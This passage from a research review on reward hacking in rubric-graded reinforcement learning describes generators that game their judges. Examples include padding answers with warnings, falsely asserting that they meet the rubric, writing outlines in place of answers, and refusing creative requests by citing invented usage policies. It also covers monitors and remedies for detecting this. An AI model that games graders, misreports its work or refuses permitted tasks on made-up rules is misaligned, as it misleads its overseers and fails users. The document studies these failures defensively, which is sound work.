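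| The style or format is suitable | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| The content is correct | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gains were in warnings and mentions, which are the easiest content to add. Advice to see a doctor suits almost any medical answer, whereas a specific fact has to be the right one for the question. This agrees with CHERRL's finding that easily produced features spread fastest, although here the judges were not mistaken, since the panel agreed that the warnings were there. The generator also improved on specific facts. That gain was smaller, but it accounted for nearly half of the total improvement because specific facts carry about half the rubric weight.

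Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims in the responses and found that both the total and the number of incorrect claims rose during training. To see whether these counts rose with the rubric score, they compared responses to the same prompt at eight points in training. Comparing different prompts would have hidden any link between higher scores and more errors, because hard questions produce both low scores and many errors.

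Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the answers contained more errors because they contained more claims. Meeting more absence-based criteria had practically no correlation with length or number of claims.

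These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two things that increase steadily during training will be correlated across eight points of the same run, whether or not one causes the other. The scores on absence-based criteria barely changed, so they could hardly have risen with length. An experiment that held length fixed while training on the same rubrics would better test whether the criteria themselves drive the growth.

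On HealthBench questions, the same model's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and incorrect claims rose there too. The tendency toward longer answers therefore carried over to questions whose rubrics were not used in training.

### When two judges' scores move apart

Yang and colleagues tracked training more closely. In runs without the remedy they developed, they trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the generator answered the 1,000 questions in HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, so it was affordable for periodic checks but not for every training response.

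Both scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between their scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

A constant bias could not produce this pattern. If the training judge always scored answers 25 points too high and the reference judge always scored them 4 points too low, their scores would differ by 29 points throughout, but both curves would still rise and fall together with the quality of the answers. For one curve to fall while the other rises, at least one judge's error has to change as the answers change.

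That still leaves two explanations. The training judge may have scored answers more generously as the generator learned what it rewarded, which would be reward hacking, or the reference judge may have scored the new style of answer too harshly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone cannot rule out the second explanation, so they also examined the answers.

Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On science questions, every late answer reached the length limit. Most readers would consider these faults, so the reference judge probably had good reason to lower its scores. An experiment with human graders would give firmer evidence.

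The reference score fell much more steeply in science. On 368 scholarly questions from ResearchQA, it peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and dropped to about 46% by step 600. The smaller models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, also declined in both subjects. Across the three sizes, the average reference score over steps 400 to 600 was 3 to 5 points below the peak in medicine and 16 to 22 points below it in science.

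Some decline from a peak is expected, because the highest of 30 noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by chance. Chance might explain part of the drop in medicine, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 16 points or more. Nearly all the configurations had only one training run, so the size of the decline and the step at which it begins could vary between runs.

All these runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B instead, the training and panel scores stayed close together. But agreement between judges can be falsely reassuring if they follow the same incomplete rubric. In this same run, the panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubric.

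### Learned habits and beliefs about the grader

Trial and error is enough to explain all these cases. A generator can learn to write "empower" without any representation of a judge, much as a model can learn to skip difficult software tests because skipping them was once rewarded. A model that can work out what its grader rewards might supply an element before ever earning credit for it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other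 set reverses the two preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when the grader disfavours them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that merely assumed everyone liked comprehensions would also use them.

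The team applied the method to a series of versions of a model from one of OpenAI's o3 training runs, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over successive versions, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a separate example, a late version answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and given stray data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones.

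The method also distinguished between models with known differences. The gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards, compared with 33 for the original. But Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can exploit a reward without acting on beliefs about it, and vice versa. Their tests covered coding style and honesty, so it is still unknown how much such beliefs affect long answers graded by rubric.

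## Detecting and reducing credit for mere mention

The exploitation rate and the gap between two judges' scores can both expose reward hacking, but measuring either requires a stronger judge to grade responses throughout training. That is expensive, so researchers have also looked for signs of hacking in the generator and the training logs.

### Comparing responses with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. If a generator has learned what a rubric requires, seeing the rubric should make little difference to what it writes.

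A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, so it can also calculate how probable it finds a finished text. At each check, the team showed the generator the rubric and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The generator then calculated the probability of those same responses twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the user's prompt:

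gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally below zero because the generator is given the rubric when it writes the responses. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it. The gap is then −0.2, so a typical token is about 18% less probable without the rubric. If training narrows the gap to −0.05, the difference shrinks to about 5%.

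In all four training runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). The turning points are better evidence, since two rising curves tend to correlate anyway. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, both points came partway through training, but the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

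The match also held for larger generators on medical prompts. With 14 billion parameters, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 200. With 32 billion, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Across the three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint's, while stopping at the training judge's peak would have given one 0.45 to 1.81 points below. Using the gap instead of the training judge to decide when to stop would therefore have raised the panel's score by less than two points in these runs.

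The gap could also narrow because the responses written with the rubric in view got worse. The team ruled this out by having the panel grade those responses during the two runs with the weaker judge. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. The untrained generator scored 0.75 and 0.65 when it could see the rubric, higher than any score training achieved without the rubric. It could already write most of what the rubrics required when given the list, so much of what training teaches may be how to guess what is on it.

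The gap doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing to the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained generator's answers when it judged without the rubric. A narrowing gap is therefore a sign that the generator follows the rubric, but not that its answers are better or more coherent.

### An agent that reads the training log

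The CHERRL team, which planted known preferences in a judge, also built an agent to find the step at which hacking begins. The agent is a language model with tools for searching and analysing data. It can see the prompts, rubrics, responses and overall scores from each step, but not the clean scores or anything else that would reveal the planted preference.

The agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses at a shortcut and measures how often the shortcut appears. It then searches for the step at which the shortcut began to spread. If it can't confirm any guess, it raises no alarm. The table shows its best results, with Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, next to those of a simpler monitor that examines each step separately.

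| Planted preference | Hacking began near step | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, word or phrase | 91 | 86 | missed |
| VerInstruct, word or phrase | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's errors add up to 120 steps, an average of 20 per run. The format preference accounts for 82 of them, but it spread so slowly that its starting point is uncertain by 142 steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also detected hacking in all six runs, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps depending on the model it used.

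The simple monitor probably missed half the cases because a single response with a warm closing line looks harmless. The habit becomes visible only when the line appears far more often than before. Giving the monitor the scores did not help.

All six runs contained hacking, so these results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had one planted preference with a large bonus, whereas an ordinary judge has many weaker, overlapping biases. The agent does not correct anything, but a developer could use its description of the shortcut and the examples it cites to revise the rubric or the judge's prompt.

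### Judges that reason before they score

Remedies can change how a judge marks criteria, which criteria a rubric contains, or how training uses the marks. None of the experiments described below scored coherence separately. The closest they came was having a judge score or compare whole responses.

A better judge improves only the marking. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B greatly reduced over-crediting but did not end it. Another option is a judge that reasons at length before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Meta and Yale, March 2026) tested what happens when generators are trained against such judges.

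The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, provided about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges built on Qwen3 models. Some of these judges learned to output a score immediately. The others first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. After training, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b than the original models had.

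Generators trained against judges that scored immediately showed ordinary reward hacking, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Their scores from the training judge rose, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. But gpt-oss-120b gave very high ratings to a generator trained against a reasoning judge with only 4 billion parameters. This difference was hard to predict from the judges' agreement on a fixed set of responses.

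But the generator, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had earned its high scores with a trick. It refused the request by citing a usage policy it had invented to fit that request, then declared the refusal appropriate. Each part belongs in a proper refusal, but together they are useless to someone who asked for a poem. The researchers had expected tricks because their early experiments had produced them, so they had added a rule and formatting safeguards to the judges' prompt.

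The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge for the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. In creative writing, the generator won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

A reference judge is therefore a weak safeguard if it has the same blind spot as the training judge. A shared blind spot was especially likely here, because the small judges had learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so judges from other companies might have been harder to fool. Reading the responses revealed the trick, which was not apparent from the scores.

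Reasoning judges worked well only if they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and longer reasoning produced generators that scored higher. Giving judges that didn't reason a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b was not enough to make up for the lack of reasoning. The method also takes a lot of compute, with 32 processors running the reasoning judge and another 32 training the generator for about 120 hours.

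### Requiring the judge to quote its evidence

Requiring a judge to quote the text that supports each mark should make it less likely to credit something missing from the response. *OPD Before RL* used this idea to regrade a model that had learned to claim that its responses met the rubric, and the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Both averages cover the same 4,096 responses to science prompts, which the model wrote after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. The judge regraded only the 3,082 responses that a keyword search had flagged for mentions of the rubric or assurances of their own quality. The remaining quarter kept their original scores. The flagged responses therefore lost an average of about 0.54, which is more than the difference between the two overall averages.

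One prompt asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The response stated that it presented the formula, derived the result, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It scored 1.0. A differently trained model wrote out the formulas, and its response scored 0.648.

Qwen3-32B did the grading in both rounds. In the first round, it returned only "true" or "false" for each criterion. In the second, the prompt told it not to give credit for mere claims of correctness and to quote the response for each content criterion it marked as met. The team then removed credit if the quoted text was missing from the response, was only a heading, or called for an answer without giving one. This check lowered the average only from 0.42 to 0.40, so most of the drop came from the new prompt. The experiment cannot separate the effect of requiring quotations from that of the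 instruction about claims.

Regrading also helped in another run, where the model learned a different shortcut, writing outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it wrote a list of points to cover, such as "Provide a quantitative example", and received 30 points out of 30. By step 896, 42.6% of responses contained at least five such instructions. Regrading with a demand for evidence cut the average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

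The study used this stricter grading only to measure responses after training, so it does not show what a generator would learn from training against the stricter judge. Quotations also improve only the marking. In the paracetamol example, a judge could quote the correct daily limit from an answer that goes on to recommend three times as much. Coherence is particularly hard to support with a quotation because it depends on how sentences fit together. The team's later grading prompt lets the judge give a mark for properties of a whole response without quoting anything.

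*OPD Before RL* also reduced the false claims by changing how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. The model that made them had first learned to imitate complete answers from a larger model. That larger model could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score, so its answers may have contained such claims. In the alternative method, the smaller model wrote its own responses, and the larger one, still seeing the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next token. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged 1.7% of the responses from the model first trained this way, compared with 75.2% from the other.

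The better-prepared model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 on regrading, but so few responses were regraded that it could not have fallen far. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o-mini applied the strict prompt to every response to a separate set of science questions. The alternative method scored 0.735 against 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 0.829 against 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The method makes the generator less likely to start with habits that the judge overrates, but it doesn't correct the marking or the criteria.

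### Adding criteria against known tricks

Negative criteria change the rubric instead of the judge. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, *AdvancedIF* (2025), which presents a benchmark and training method for following instructions, reports that generators fooled judges with stray artefacts and long evaluations of their own work. It proposes criteria that penalise such tricks. Yang and colleagues describe these as a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, and point out that someone has to write them.

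A fixed set of criteria suits habits that recur across prompts, such as self-praise, because the same criterion can apply to every response in a training run. A criterion against a false dosage helps only with questions about that drug. General criteria have had mixed results elsewhere. Two made almost no difference in experiments by Ryu and colleagues, but one heavily weighted criterion against indirect and off-topic answers may have contributed to the success of the checklists for everyday requests.

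A developer could add a criterion against incoherence in the same way, but the judge would still have to recognise incoherence. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested missed about two-thirds of the real changes in meaning, so judges like them may not be able to do this.

### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric is a steady target. Once a generator finds a cheap way to meet a criterion, every later step can reinforce it. Rubric Dropout, the remedy that Yang and colleagues developed, removes a random share of the criteria at each training step and scores responses only on the rest:

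reward = weights of the kept criteria that the response meets ÷ weights of all the kept criteria

Each selection keeps at least three criteria. All responses to one prompt are scored on the same selection, because GRPO compares them with one another, and the next step uses a new selection. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

Suppose one response leads its group by four points because it contains a single phrase worth four points, and another leads by four because it states four facts worth one point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads shrink to two points on average. But the first response loses its whole lead in half of the steps, while the second does so in only one step out of 16, so the generator gets a much less reliable signal from the phrase. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather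 than an established explanation.

The runs with dropout used the same three model sizes and two judges as the runs without it. The table shows the reference judge's average score late in training, from step 400 to 600.

| Model size (parameters) | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | ResearchQA: no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
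| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 7 points on ResearchQA and 3 on HealthBench-Hard. The 3-point gain is doubtful because a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The team ran few settings twice, so the other small gains in medicine may be no more stable. The gains in science are larger and appear at all three sizes.

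Even with dropout, scores fell well below their peaks. On ResearchQA, the largest model lost 21.5 points by step 600 without dropout, 18.0 with 30% of the criteria dropped and 16.4 with 50%. Dropout hardly changed the peaks, and the model's peak without it was about ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. Stopping training at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, but a developer would need a reference judge, or a signal such as the self-internalization gap, to identify the peak.

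Over-crediting also remained common. At step 600, the training judge marked 43.4% of the science criteria as met when the reference judge did not, and dropping half the criteria during training reduced this to 34.7%. In medicine, the share fell from 41.5% to 37.9%. The judge and its prompt were the same in every run, so the reduction came from the generator, which dropout made less dependent on criteria that the judge marks badly.

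The improvement was greatest on criteria that require some thought. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model met 55.9% of the ResearchQA criteria that call for a comparison, up from 41.9%. On HealthBench-Hard, it met 44.0% of the criteria about adapting to the user's situation, up from 31.3%. Criteria about communication hardly changed. The responses were also more varied, but that doesn't show they were more coherent. The reference judge still scored responses with a rubric, so it could miss any fault the rubric didn't cover.

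Dropping more criteria did not always help. At 60% dropout, the largest model's medical score was half a point lower than with none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what a good answer needs. Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. It scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, and led to slightly more over-crediting. This may be because responses differ most on the criteria that the model has begun to exploit in some of them.

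Dropout is less effective when criteria overlap. The rubric about nursemaid's elbow has one criterion that requires the phrase "ligament laxity" and another that requires an explanation involving it. If dropout removes each with probability one half, both are gone in only a quarter of the steps, and in the rest at least one still rewards the phrase. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes all the criteria in a group together. Compared with dropping half the criteria separately, it raised the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the three model sizes and two subjects.

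### Revising the rubric

Rubric Dropout uses the existing rubric without filling its gaps. Several other methods try to fill them and differ mainly in the responses they learn from.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) revises rubrics while the generator trains. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that a rubric written beforehand can miss faults that appear only as the generator changes, so their method compares pairs of responses to find new criteria. This should keep the rubric closer to the generator's current behavior, but the method can find a fault only after it has appeared in a response.

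Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimisation comes mainly from rewards that don't separate excellent responses from merely good ones, because training pushes the generator towards the top of the scale. An untrained generator rarely writes excellent responses, so they build rubrics by comparing strong and varied responses from other sources, such as more capable models. They report that this substantially reduces over-optimisation. The method improves the choice of criteria, but the responses it compares are good ones, not ones that exploit the rubric.

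*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding exploits in a rubric before training begins. The method alternates between attacking the rubric and repairing it. In the attack, a language model writes a response meant to earn full marks despite a serious fault. One judge checks that it does earn full marks, and another checks that the fault is real and serious. In the repair, a language model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the faulty response now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are still intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision.

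For a question about the capital of France, the original rubric checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that also places France's capital in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check that catches the error. The same kind of repair could also catch a contradiction, if the attacking model happened to write one.

The team measured rubric quality on nine sets of questions by checking how often each rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question did so 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for those from *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for those from RubricArmor. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.36 to 4.66.

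Writing out a faulty response was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. A written faulty response shows exactly what the rubric fails to penalise, and another model can check it, whereas an imagined fault may lead to a criterion that penalises good answers.

The RubricArmor team then trained three generators on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares whole responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 39.6% of its comparisons after training with RubricArmor and 40.0% with *Chasing the Tail*. With a correction for length, RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9%. The team takes this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since longer answers are a common way to exploit a rubric.

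The evidence is indirect because the training tests compare final results without measuring undeserved credit. The judge was GPT-4.1, which preferred invented refusals to creative writing in the March 2026 study. Nothing suggests that these generators learned the same shortcut, but a high win rate cannot rule out one that the judge also rewards.

### Testing rubrics on questions without an answer

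*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics but does not repair them. Each of its 169 tasks has a few documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents cannot support. An honest response has to explain what is missing. Each task also has a key, hidden from the model that writes the rubric, that lists the allowed claims.

One task requires a single, unhedged percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model offered 15 points for giving a percentage, 15 for not hedging and 20 for putting the chance of preventing infection at 0.0%. The answer "0.0%" scored 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be estimated scored 36. The rubric rewarded giving a number,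 even though a lack of trials is not evidence that a drug never works.

Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics and had Claude Opus 5 write answers designed to exploit them. A rubric failed if the exploiting answer broke the key and still scored at least as high as the honest one. On the 150 tasks in the main comparison, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics written from the key never failed on those 45 tasks, which suggests that the models' rubrics were at fault and the tasks could be graded.

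A simple instruction did not solve the problem. When the team told three models to make sure the rubric rewarded faithful handling of the evidence, failures on the 45 hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would easily explain, and that result was borderline. The team did not check whether the new rubrics began to reward refusals on questions that have an answer.

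Whether a rubric holds up also depends partly on luck. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks, some rubrics failed while others held up. Testing one rubric is therefore a poor guide to whether the next one the same model writes will hold up.

The failure rates also depend heavily on the model that decides whether an answer breaks the key. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only that model. Claude Opus 5 found failures in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6-sol in 76%. RubricArmor depends on a similar decision, because it repairs only the faults that its own quality judge confirms. If that judge is too lenient, the rubric can pass every round of attack and still reward the same faults in training.
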